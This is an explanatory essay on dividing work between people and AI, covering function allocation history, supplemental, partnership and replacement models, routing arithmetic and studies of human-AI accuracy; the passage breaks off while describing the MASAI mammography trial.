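# Dividing work between people and AI: supplemental, partnership and replacement models, and who prevails when they disagree

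## What is being divided, and three ways to divide it

Anyone who brings an AI system into a workplace has to decide which parts of the work the system does, which parts people keep, and whose decision takes effect when the two disagree. Engineers and psychologists have worked on the general problem since the mid-twentieth century. They call it function allocation, which means deciding which functions to assign to people, to machines or to both. They began with air traffic control and went on to cockpits, nuclear plants and military systems. Much of their vocabulary also applies to AI, though the machines they first considered could do far less.

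Work can be divided between people and AI in roughly three ways. In the supplemental model, a person performs the function and makes the decisions, and the AI adds advice, a check or a warning. In the partnership model, the person and the AI each do part of the work, and either may hand cases or subtasks to the other. In the replacement model, the AI performs the whole function, and people at most monitor it or handle exceptions. Real systems are easy to misclassify, mostly because "the work" includes several things that can be assigned separately.

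### Function, task, authority and responsibility

A function is something the whole system must get done, whoever or whatever does it, such as detecting a fault or deciding on a loan. The performer need not be a person or a computer. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role ...* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a review by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the example of a tube rupturing in a nuclear plant's steam generator, when natural circulation of water can keep the core cool with nobody controlling the flow. A task is a piece of work that one performer carries out towards a function. Most functions consist of several tasks, which can be divided among different performers.

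Authority is the right to make a decision that takes effect. Responsibility is the duty to answer for the outcome to a customer, manager, regulator or court.

In ordinary jobs, one person often does the work, has the authority and bears the responsibility, so the three terms are easily confused. At a bank, for example, a program might score and rank loan applications, while a loan officer grants or refuses each loan and the bank answers to its regulator if the lending turns out to be discriminatory. The program does most of the work, the officer has the authority and the bank bears the responsibility. If the bank then lets the program approve small loans on its own, the program gains authority over those loans, but the bank is still responsible for them.

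Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, distinguish more finely between initiative (who starts a task), control (who decides how it gets done) and decision-making (who has the final say). They cite earlier work in which users typically preferred to let an AI start an unfamiliar task while keeping control and the final decision for themselves.

Responsibility is probably the easiest part to misassign, because an employer can assign it by writing a name on a form, whether or not that person can do what it requires. Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role* that people cannot properly supervise an AI that processes more data than they could and uses a model they do not understand, and are therefore unsuited to bear responsibility for its recommendations. They offer this as a starting point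 for a design method and do not test it. It is surely too sweeping as a claim about all AI, since a machine's arithmetic, for example, is often easy to check. Still, it suggests asking of any division of work whether the person who answers for the outcome can find out if the machine is right.

### The Fitts list

Function allocation began in March 1951, when ten psychologists, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as their editor, delivered a report on future air traffic control to the US Air Navigation Development Board. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) lists what human operators and machines each did better, to help decide which functions each should perform.

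The list has eleven statements, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint in full. Humans appeared to surpass the machines of the day at

- detecting small amounts of light or sound,
- perceiving patterns of light or sound,
- improvising and using flexible procedures,
- storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts at the right time,
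- reasoning inductively,
- exercising judgement.

Machines appeared to surpass humans at

- responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely,
- performing repetitive, routine tasks,
- storing information briefly and then erasing it completely,
- reasoning deductively, including computation,
- doing many different things at once.

Taken literally, this means automating whatever the machine does better and leaving the rest to the operator. The psychologists were more careful. They compared people only with "present-day machines" and added that nobody could foresee what engineers might build later. They also recognised that costs, training and the upkeep of skills could affect the choice.

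That caution proved right, since storing huge amounts of information and perceiving patterns in images or sound are now at least as true of ordinary software as of people. Dickerson and colleagues think the two-column comparison may have no role in future allocation decisions, now that machines rival or exceed people at some tasks that once looked uniquely human.

The dated entries are the lesser problem, since anyone could update them. The critics whom de Winter and Dodou survey mostly object to sorting functions into columns. The list has no place for a function that people and machines do equally well, or that both do badly. It also leaves out fatigue, motivation, job satisfaction, time pressure and changes in circumstances during the work. In 1994, William Rouse wondered why a function should belong strictly to one performer when in many situations either could do it acceptably.

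Sidney Dekker and David Woods went furthest in 2002, when they argued that the list rests on a "substitution myth", the belief that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses, so a machine can simply stand in for a person at a given point. In their view, handing work to a computer changes the work that remains and creates new, often unexpected, human strengths and weaknesses. They advised developers to stop asking who does what and ask instead how automated systems could coordinate with people as team players.

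De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory, not as a design procedure. They argue that it captures the most important regularity of automation: functions get automated where the machine surpasses the human, and automating makes no sense where it does not. Even Nehemiah Jordan, a severe critic, conceded in 1963 that the facts in every existing version of the list were correct, and a 1997 review found that practitioners still used the list or its variants more than any other technique. This is a fair defence of the list as an account of why organisations automate what they do, but it doesn't answer Dekker and Woods, who object to what happens to the people afterwards. The idea of matching strengths to weaknesses has outlived the list's particular entries. Begum and Aqlan (2025), in *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*, examined 17 studies closely and found this idea among the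 recurring themes.

Fitts and colleagues had foreseen part of this problem, and urged great caution about assuming that people can watch complex automatic machines and take over when the machines break down. People with little to do grow bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, and an air traffic controller who has not been following the traffic cannot decide well in an emergency. The psychologists called monitoring one of the worst work situations for keeping a person alert. They proposed that machines monitor people instead, for instance by making it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, expected some readers to disagree and thought research could settle the matter.

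### Levels and stages of automation

The Fitts list assigns each function to either a person or a machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank replaced this binary choice with a scale of ten levels of automation, which *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) summarises as running from manual work to full automation, where the machine completes the entire task without human intervention.

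At levels five and six, in the middle, the machine does nearly the same work. At level five, known as management by consent, it carries out an action after the person approves it. At level six, known as management by exception, Dickerson and colleagues describe the machine as acting and informing the operator, who can intervene within a set time. If the operator does nothing, the action doesn't happen at level five but stands at level six. A distracted operator therefore keeps full authority under consent but loses it under exception for as long as the distraction lasts.

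A single number for a whole system doesn't show which parts of the work the machine does. It may do everything up to the decision and nothing after it, or the other way round. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the handling of a function into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A hospital monitor, for example, measures a patient's heart rate and works out the trend without help, while a nurse or doctor decides on the treatment and gives it. Acquisition and analysis are high on the scale, and decision and action are at the bottom. Dickerson and colleagues read the approach as favouring machines for perceiving and identifying, and people for deciding, so something of the 1951 list survives in it.

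The list, the scale and the stages were all originally meant to help a designer divide the work in advance. Some AI models can now make part of that choice themselves, so it is no longer obvious who divides the work. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) reports an experiment with four models that could begin a task by acting alone or by involving a human. Two models, Qwen 3.8 27B and GPT 5.6 Sol, always began alone when the AI's route to the goal was shorter or the routes were equal. When the human's route was shorter, they involved the human in 82.5% of first decisions. A third, Command A+, showed a weaker version of the same shift, at 77.5%. This comparison is a correlation across a handful of models, so it cannot show that greater capability causes models to share work more selectively.

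### The three models defined

To classify most systems, it is enough to ask who performs the function, who decides, who can stop whom, and what happens if someone switches the AI off.

| Question | Supplemental | Partnership | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who performs the function? | The person; the AI adds advice, a check or a warning | Both, each doing part; either may hand over cases or subtasks | The AI; people at most monitor it or handle exceptions |
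| Who decides? | The person | Whoever holds the case or subtask, unless a rule reserves the decision | The AI |
| Who can stop whom? | The person can ignore the AI; the AI can object but not block | Either may be able to stop the other; the rules have to say when | A person may have a stop or veto, which works only if someone is watching |
| What happens if someone switches the AI off? | The work goes on without the advice or the check, perhaps more slowly | Part of the work stops until people take it up | The function stops unless people can take all of it over |

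The last question is the hardest to answer misleadingly, because what happens when the system goes down for an afternoon doesn't depend on whether the supplier calls it an assistant or the employer leaves every job title unchanged. The test can still mislead. People who have relied on an advisory system for years may find that they can no longer manage without it, even though on paper they performed the function all along.

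The question about stopping gives the most trouble in practice. Fitts and colleagues imagined a device that would prevent a controller from putting two aircraft in the same space. Such a system is supplemental because it leaves nearly everything to the person, but it can overrule that person on one point. A description of any model therefore needs to state separately which decision takes precedence when the person and the AI disagree.

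Levels five and six also belong to different models. At level five, the operator must approve each action before the machine carries it out. The person decides and the machine acts, so this is a partnership divided by stage. At level six, the machine decides, acts and then allows a short time for objections. This is replacement with monitoring, because the machine performs the whole function and the operator can only stop it.

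The models apply to functions rather than jobs or products, and one machine can contain more than one of them. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) gives the example of a car, whose transmission is fully automatic but whose safety systems work with the driver to watch blind spots and prevent skids. The essay also argues that AI cannot automate and collaborate on the same task at the same time. The partnership model is compatible with that if "task" means something small, because within a shared function, a person or a machine is doing each subtask at any given moment.

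Subtasks are rarely independent. Zinsli and colleagues show this with an invented heating and ventilation company that wants AI to help prepare its quotations. For each subtask, they list AI functions that could support the person and functions that could automate the subtask completely. The planner learns about the building by analysing its data, and needs that knowledge later to judge whether a proposed system is suitable. In their finished design the planner therefore analyses the data without AI, even though automating the analysis seems an obvious way to save work. The AI comes in at the planning step, where it supplies evidence for and against the planner's own ideas. A designer who scored each subtask separately, as with the Fitts list, would have missed the connection between the analysis and the later judgement.

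### Other names for similar arrangements

Supplemental, partnership and replacement are descriptive names, and other authors use different ones. The closest match is in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, which distinguishes automation, augmentation and collaboration. These correspond well to replacement, supplemental and partnership, respectively. In automation, the system performs the entire task and may tell the human what it decided and why. In augmentation, the system provides information or a recommendation, and the human remains responsible for any decision. In collaboration, information or commands must flow in both directions, and both parties must adapt what they do in response.

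A theoretical model by the economist Susan Athey, of Stanford, and colleagues at the University of Toronto corresponds less closely. Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford Graduate School of Business, explains that they sort AI into four types, two in which the AI has the right to decide and two in which the human does. Where the AI decides, "replacement AI" works well enough to do without the human, while "unreliable AI" makes mistakes that people have to catch and correct. Where the human decides, "augmentation AI" is a high-quality system that supports employees without reducing their motivation, for instance by ranking job applications. "Antagonistic AI" produces results that conflict with what the employee would prefer, so the employee works harder to influence the outcome.

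In the table's terms, augmentation and antagonistic AI are both supplemental, and replacement AI fits the replacement model. Unreliable AI is also closer to replacement than to partnership, because the AI keeps the authority while people correct its errors. Partnership has no category of its own because Athey and her co-authors ask who is in charge, not how people and AI divide the cases. Their model also accounts for effort. People who know that the AI will decide have less reason to pay attention, so a firm may do better to leave a person in charge even where the AI would decide better. In some cases, a better AI can leave the firm worse off. This result is theoretical, and Miller's account gives no workplace data to support it, but it shows that assigning a decision to whoever would make it better is not a safe rule.

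Afroogh and colleagues start from the task instead and match it to a role by risk and complexity. They give autonomous AI the simple, low-risk tasks, such as approving a routine request for time off, and most of the initiative, control and decision-making passes to the system. Assistive or collaborative AI suits moderate cases, with agency balanced between the two sides. Adversarial AI is for work that is both risky and complex, such as a difficult medical diagnosis: people keep the main say, and the AI challenges their assumptions. (This is a different thing from antagonistic AI, despite the name. An adversarial system puts counterarguments to a person who is already trying to decide well. An antagonistic one gives people a motive to try.)

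Autonomous AI is the replacement model, and adversarial AI is a demanding form of the supplemental one. The assistive or collaborative role includes both supplemental systems, which propose options for a human to choose from, and partnerships, in which the system passes subtasks to whichever partner is more capable. Knowing that a system is "assistive" is therefore not enough to know who decides. Afroogh and colleagues say that their framework still needs validation in particular fields, and their matching of roles to tasks is best taken as a proposal.

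### One control room, three ways

An invented example illustrates the differences. Two operators on each shift and an AI system handle alarms in a plant control room. The function is to find out what each alarm means and respond before a fault does damage. Many alarms are trivial, several can come from a single cause, and occasionally one is serious.

Under the supplemental model, the operators read every alarm, work out the cause and respond. The AI shows a probable cause next to each alarm and warns when an operator seems to have overlooked an alarm. An operator who thinks the AI is wrong ignores it, and if the AI goes down, the operators keep working without its hints.

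Under the partnership model, the AI handles familiar alarms, such as those from a sensor known to be unreliable, by itself and passes the ones it cannot classify to the operators. The operators can take back any alarm, or send the AI a batch of routine ones when they are busy. If the AI goes down, the operators handle its share of the alarms as well.

Under the replacement model, the AI receives all the alarms, diagnoses the faults and acts on them, closing a valve or slowing a pump without asking. The operators watch a summary screen, and the AI calls them when it cannot resolve a problem. If the AI goes down, nobody handles the alarms until the operators take over a job they may not have done for months.

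## The supplemental model: AI as adviser or second check

Under the supplemental model, the AI produces a score, a warning or a draft for each case, and a person then judges the case and makes the final decision. Examples include a radiologist who looks at a program's marks on a scan and a doctor whose records system flags a prescription. The AI affects the outcome only through the person, so even excellent advice has no effect unless the person acts on it.

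Designers can show the AI's advice with the case, before the person has formed a view, or only after the person has given a first answer. Many experimenters wait for the first answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses the judge-advisor procedure, in which participants make a prediction, see the AI's advice and then make a final prediction. The difference between the two predictions shows how far the advice moved them. The AI can also give advice only when someone asks, or check every case in the background and show a message only when it finds a problem.

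### Advice on request and background checks

Advice on request can leave errors uncaught, because people mostly ask when they already have doubts. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) describes an experiment in which a student picks a course that breaks the scheduling rules and the academic adviser doesn't notice at first. In one version, the AI checks automatically and flags the error. In the other, the adviser has to call up the AI to find it, which an adviser who suspects nothing would have little reason to do outside an experiment.

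Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, first built its AI Consult tool to run when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Penda then rebuilt the tool to run in the background whenever a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medications. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or leave. A red alert appears as a pop-up that the clinician must read and acknowledge before going on, though the clinician still decides what to do.

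Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

The study compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff at Penda and OpenAI, whose model the tool used, wrote the study. The reviewers judged written records, which the tool prompts clinicians to complete, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather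 than the care. The largest fall, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where better notes would make the most difference.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose a person detects 85% of the hazards in a plant, an AI detects 80%, and either may raise a flag. If their errors are independent, the AI also detects 80% of the hazards that the person misses. Both miss 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% of the hazards, so together they detect 97%.

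False alarms accumulate in the same way. If the person wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases and the AI 7%, the probability that neither flags a harmless case is 0.95 × 0.93 = 0.8835, so the combined false-alarm rate is 11.65%.

Whether the AI's help is worthwhile depends on how rare hazards are. Among 10,000 cases with 100 real hazards, the person alone finds 85 and raises 495 false alarms. With the AI, they find 97 and raise about 1,153. That is roughly 55 more false alarms for each extra hazard found, which may be acceptable if the hazard is an explosion but not if it is a misfiled form.

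The 97% is close to a best case, because people and machines often miss the same things. Both may depend on the same faulty sensor, or the AI may have learned from the records of inspectors who overlooked a certain kind of crack. In the table, the two detection rates stay at 85% and 80%, but some hazards are invisible to both. Errors on the remaining hazards are still independent.

| Hazards invisible to both | Detected together | Gain over the person alone |
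|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 12.0 points |
| 5% | 93.4% | 8.4 points |
| 10% | 89.4% | 4.4 points |
| 15% | 85.0% | None |

In the last row, the AI misses everything the person misses and adds only false alarms. Its detection rate is 80% in every row, so a buyer can't judge how useful the check is from a supplier's accuracy figure. The buyer needs to know how many of the staff's misses the AI catches.

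The calculation also assumes that the person acts on every correct flag. If they accept only three in four, the 97% drops to 94%. False alarms make this worse, since people who see too many begin to ignore all flags. At Penda, early versions raised red alerts whenever parts of the patient's history were missing. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinicians' work too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold and kept red alerts for problems such as missing vital signs.

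### Before or after the person's own judgement

The usual reason for making people answer first is to avoid anchoring, the tendency to keep a judgement close to whatever one saw beforehand. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 American doctors, who diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, by then an old model. One group saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. The other group answered using conventional resources, entered their answers into the system and then revised them. In both groups the AI also compared its analysis with the doctor's and commented on each diagnosis.

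The doctors who answered first scored 75% without the AI and 82% after seeing its output. Those who saw the AI's output first scored 85%. The trial was too small to distinguish this three-point difference from chance, but seeing the output first gave a statistically significant advantage of 8.9 points on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment. After the doctors who answered first saw the output, their scores on these parts rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

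Anchoring also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had. The researchers added this analysis after the trial, but the result is easy to explain because the model had been given the doctor's answer. A second check that includes the first answer loses much of the independence that the 97% depends on. A simple remedy would probably be to run the AI on the case alone and withhold its result until the person has answered.

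*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared five protocols, or fixed rules for who sees what and when, in four areas of medicine. "Traditional" support shows the reader the AI's advice with the case, and "inhibition" makes the reader answer before seeing it. Under "displacement", the first reader never sees the AI's output. If the AI agrees with that reader, the answer stands. If it disagrees, a second reader decides the case without knowing why it was referred. "Foreclosure" means no AI, and "replacement" means AI alone.

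| Accuracy | Knee MRI (14 readers, 240 cases) | ECG (44 readers, 20 cases) | Spine X-ray (16 readers, 18 cases) | Endoscopy (256 readers, up to 90 videos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with the case | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Own answer first, then advice | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Second reader on disagreement | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |
| No AI | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |

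Calling in a second reader gave the highest accuracy in three of the four areas, though for X-rays its lead over answering first was not significant. This protocol fits the supplemental model because a person always gives the final answer and the AI only determines whether a case gets a second look. However, Cabitza and colleagues simulated the second reader by drawing at random from the first answers their participants had already given.

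The simulated result is the same as a majority vote among the AI and two readers. With readers at 76% and the AI at 80%, as in the MRI study, the majority can be right in three ways. The first reader and the AI are both right (0.608), the first reader is wrong but the AI and the second reader are right (0.146), or the AI is wrong but both readers are right (0.116). These probabilities add up to 87%, the figure in the table. For endoscopy the same calculation gives 89%, but the simulation gave 85%, as one would expect if doctors tend to misread the same videos. In ECG the readers were right only 54% of the time, so adding a second one helped little.

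Part of the advantage also comes from the extra reader. In the MRI study, the AI and the first reader disagreed on 32% of cases, so the protocol requires about a third more readings than single reading. The study did not compare this with other ways a hospital could use the extra reading time.

People who answered before seeing the AI's advice did worse than the AI alone in MRI, ECG and endoscopy. In the two studies that tested both protocols, results were 7 and 16 points lower when people answered first than when the advice came with the case. The gap between protocols in the ECG study is somewhat uncertain, because different people worked under each one and nobody measured how well the group that saw advice with the case would have done without it.

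Together with the trial by Everett and colleagues, this is fairly weak evidence that holding advice back makes decisions more accurate. But in the studies that compared the order, the AI was more accurate than the unaided readers, so anyone who relied on it more would tend to do better. With a weak AI, the order might well have the opposite effect. *When Should AI Follow?* (2025), a modelling study without human participants, found that having the AI build on a person's work does best when that person is a high performer. Apart from immediate accuracy, Cabitza and colleagues think that having people answer first carries less risk of them losing their skills, though they did not measure this.

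### Whether a person with AI beats the better of the two

Employers usually want to know whether staff do better with AI than without it. A harder test is whether staff using AI do better than both staff alone and AI alone. If one of them is more accurate alone, the employer would get more accurate decisions by leaving the other out.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23.

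The losses occurred in tasks that required choosing among fixed options (−0.27). Tasks that required creating something, such as text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19. That gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant.

Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered more. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In sorting pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task can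 also tell when the AI is wrong. This hypothesis is plausible because in more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

Nearly all of this concerned older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 effect sizes that also included AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 when outlying experiments were excluded. The pattern was the same as for older AI, even though the set of studies was almost completely different.

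These figures are open to some doubt. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each step, and small experiments reported larger benefits over people alone than large ones did, which can be a sign that disappointing small studies went unpublished. Because peer review takes time, much of the published evidence probably concerns models that are no longer the best. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in 2024, but in 2026 they were associated with larger improvements over people alone. Experiments that divided the work into parts also did better in 2026, which is an argument for partnership. Both 2026 findings are correlations across very different experiments.

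The trial by Everett and colleagues follows the main pattern. The AI alone averaged 87%, higher than doctors with AI, whether the doctor or the AI went first, although the differences were not significant. In an earlier trial with the same cases, doctors using an ordinary chatbot did no better than doctors without one, and significantly worse than the chatbot alone. The design of the exchange in the Everett trial therefore probably helped, but the doctors still did not outperform the AI.

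*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an exception. Participants decided how much stock to order, always with a suggestion from a conventional algorithm. When a language model also advised them, they scored on average about 10% higher than the better of the person alone and the language model alone. The experiment covered three demand scenarios, so it shows that a combination can outperform both but gives little evidence of how often this happens.

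An AI adviser also seems to help more when it reliably signals that it might be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment with several AI advisers that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The experiment measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. When AUC was 0.1 higher, the person and AI together were about two percentage points more accurate relative to the better of the two alone. Buyers who compare systems only by accuracy would miss this difference.

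Some employers cannot let the AI decide, because the law forbids it or a mistake would be too serious. For them, the relevant comparison is between people with AI help and people alone, and people with AI help clearly do better. If the AI could legally and safely decide alone, the employer needs a reason other than accuracy to keep a person in charge.

### Advice that agrees and advice that corrects

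An adviser is most useful where the person's own judgement is weak. But people often decide how far to trust an adviser by how often it agrees with them when they feel sure, and an AI trained to help where they are weak may do badly on the cases they feel sure about. If it does, they disregard its advice even where they need it. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) calls this the trade-off between complementarity and alignment, which here means agreement with the user's judgement.

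In a simple model of how people use AI advice, a person keeps their own answer when their confidence is above some threshold. Otherwise, they follow the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them on cases where they are confident.

A more accurate AI adviser can lead to worse decisions if people follow its advice less often. Suppose a person gets half of their uncertain cases right unaided, and follows an AI on those cases as often as it agrees with them on the cases they are confident about. One AI is right on 80% of the uncertain cases and agrees with the person on 90% of the confident ones, so the person gets 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77% of the uncertain cases right. A new version is right on 85% of the uncertain cases but agrees on only 70% of the confident ones, so the person gets 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 50 = 74.5% right.

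A single model that learns one weighting for everybody may have to compromise when different cases call for different rules. In a simulated admissions task that Amin and colleagues built, test scores were the better predictor for privileged applicants, whom evaluators judged confidently, while school grades were better for underprivileged applicants, about whom evaluators were unsure. The remedy is to train two models, one to reproduce people's judgements where they are confident and the other to be accurate where they are unsure. For each case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident. The system chooses only which model advises, and the person still makes every decision.

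Amin and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and dog breeds, which they often confuse. People alone were right 65.1% of the time. The human-AI team's accuracy was 69.1% with a standard model, 70.9% with a single model trained to maximise team accuracy, and 75.1% with the two-model system. In the admissions simulation, the two-model system's advantage over a single model was greatest when the two kinds of case were about equally common, and it shrank as one became much more common than the other.

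The team decisions, however, were simulated. Amin and colleagues used data from real people to estimate how often and how confidently people answer, then modelled their responses to advice with the same rule used to design the system. The test therefore shows that the remedy works if people behave as the rule assumes. The two-model system scored 82.6% on its own, so giving the simulated person the final say lowered the score by about 7.5 points in this test.

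A model trained to agree with confident people is also less useful as a second check, because it shares their blind spots. Under the rule this makes no difference, because confident people never change their answers. In practice they sometimes do. Korom and colleagues describe a clinician who removed an unnecessary antibiotic after a red alert. An adviser that had learned to agree with confident prescribers might have shown a green tick instead.

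## The partnership model: sharing cases and subtasks

Under the supplemental model, a person works through every case, including those the AI would have got right alone. A partnership can save some of that time by dividing the work between people and AI. They can divide it by case, with each handling some cases from start to finish. For example, a chatbot might settle simple customer complaints while staff settle the rest. They can also divide it by subtask, with each performing one stage of every case. Software might extract the facts from every insurance claim, and an assessor would then set the payment.

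When a person and an AI share work by case, their overall accuracy is the average of their two accuracies, weighted by how many cases each takes. When they share it by subtask, every case goes through both, and a mistake at an early stage usually leads to a mistake at the next. Suppose an AI finds the right cause for 95% of alarms, and an operator chooses the right response to 96% of the alarms that the AI has diagnosed correctly. Then 0.95 × 0.96 = 91.2% of alarms are handled correctly, which is lower than either figure. If the operator also notices and corrects half of the wrong diagnoses, the total rises to 93.6%.

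### Which cases go to the person

Sharing by case requires a routing rule, which determines who gets each case. A sensible rule compares expected losses, meaning the probability of an error multiplied by what the error costs. A case should go to the person when

(person's error rate × cost of an error) + cost of the person's time < AI's error rate × cost of an error.

The rule leaves out the AI's running cost, which is usually small next to a salary.

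Take the plant control room again, with these invented figures:

| Type of alarm | Share of alarms | AI is right | Operator is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70% | 99% | 92% |
| Unusual | 30% | 75% | 88% |

If the AI handles the routine alarms and the operator handles the unusual ones, together they get 0.70 × 99 + 0.30 × 88 = 95.7% right, compared with 91.8% for the AI alone and 90.8% for the operator alone. Out of 1,000 alarms, that is 43 mistakes instead of 82 or 92, respectively, and the operator handles only 300 alarms.

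The cost of the operator's time matters only for the unusual alarms, where the operator makes 13 fewer mistakes per 100 than the AI. If each alarm takes $20 of the operator's time, handing it over is worthwhile when a mistake costs more than 20 ÷ 0.13, or about $154. On routine alarms the operator makes more mistakes than the AI, so no cost of error would justify the handover. Real plants also have to price different mistakes separately, because shutting down a pump unnecessarily costs far less than ignoring a real leak. An AI that makes more mistakes than the operator may still be the better choice for a case if its mistakes are less expensive.

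The hours available often limit how many cases people can handle. If the operators have time for only 200 of the 300 unusual alarms, overall accuracy falls to 94.4%, and they should get the alarms on which they have the greatest advantage over the AI. Some systems also change the routing as the workload rises.

### When the AI misjudges what is routine

The 95.7% figure depends on being able to tell routine alarms from unusual ones before assigning them. Usually the AI does this sorting, based on its confidence or on how closely an alarm resembles earlier ones. If it mistakes an unusual alarm for a routine one, it handles the alarm itself and the operator never sees it.

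How much harm this does depends on how often the AI is right about the alarms it wrongly keeps. On average it is right on 75% of unusual alarms, but it probably does worse on those it mistakes for routine, because it will tend to give them the routine response. The last column of this table shows the results if it is right on only 40% of them.

| Unusual alarms the AI wrongly keeps | Overall accuracy if it is right on 75% of them | Overall accuracy if it is right on 40% of them |
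|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 10% | 95.3% | 94.3% |
| 20% | 94.9% | 92.8% |
| 30% | 94.5% | 91.4% |

In the bottom right corner, routing does worse than leaving every alarm to the AI. If the AI is right on 75% of unusual alarms overall but only 40% of those it fails to recognise as unusual, it must be right on 90% of those it does recognise. It passes these to an operator who is right on 88%, so the partnership hands over the wrong cases even though neither party has become less accurate.

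The opposite mistake, passing on routine alarms needlessly, mostly wastes time. For every tenth of the routine alarms passed on this way, accuracy falls by about half a point and the operator gets 70 alarms on top of 300. Staff quickly notice the extra alarms and complain. Because they never see the alarms that the AI keeps, the plant would have to look for mistakes among those, for instance by giving operators a random sample.

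### Easy cases to the AI, hard ones to people

*Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* (Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, 2025) uses a mathematical model to find the best division of judgement tasks when the amount of human work available is fixed. In the model, an AI can handle a task alone, support a person who handles it, or stay out of it. The best choice depends on two kinds of complementarity. Between-task complementarity, which roughly means that the AI is better at some tasks and people at others, favours automation. Within-task complementarity, which means that a person and an AI do better together on a task than either would alone, favours support.

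They checked the model against data from an experiment in which people classified images with and without AI support. When both kinds of complementarity were present, the best division consistently had the AI classify the relatively easy images alone, support people on the images where the two performed about equally well, and leave the relatively difficult ones to people working without it. This division uses all three models of dividing work, each for different cases within one job.

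Much of the benefit comes from giving people more time for the images on which they make a difference. An AI can therefore raise overall performance by taking the easy images, even if it is no better at them than people are. An employer who compares the AI with staff separately on each kind of case would miss this benefit.

Leaving people without AI on the hardest cases is more debatable. Afroogh and colleagues would use AI there to challenge people's assumptions, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that where people alone outperformed AI alone, people with AI did better than either. The disagreement may come from different meanings of "difficult". Advice from an AI that is slightly worse than the person can still catch slips, but advice from one that is mostly wrong wastes time and may mislead. Leaving hard cases to people also assumes that people do better than the AI on cases that are difficult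 for the AI. Where the AI is still more accurate, accuracy is not a reason to leave those cases to people.

### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, which is hard to sustain where radiologists are scarce. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish randomised trial, used an AI score to decide which mammograms a second radiologist would read.

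In the study that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the AI system Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of all examinations at each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see every score. For scores of 8 and above, they read the images first unaided and then with the AI's marks on suspicious areas. They had instructions to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false positive. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

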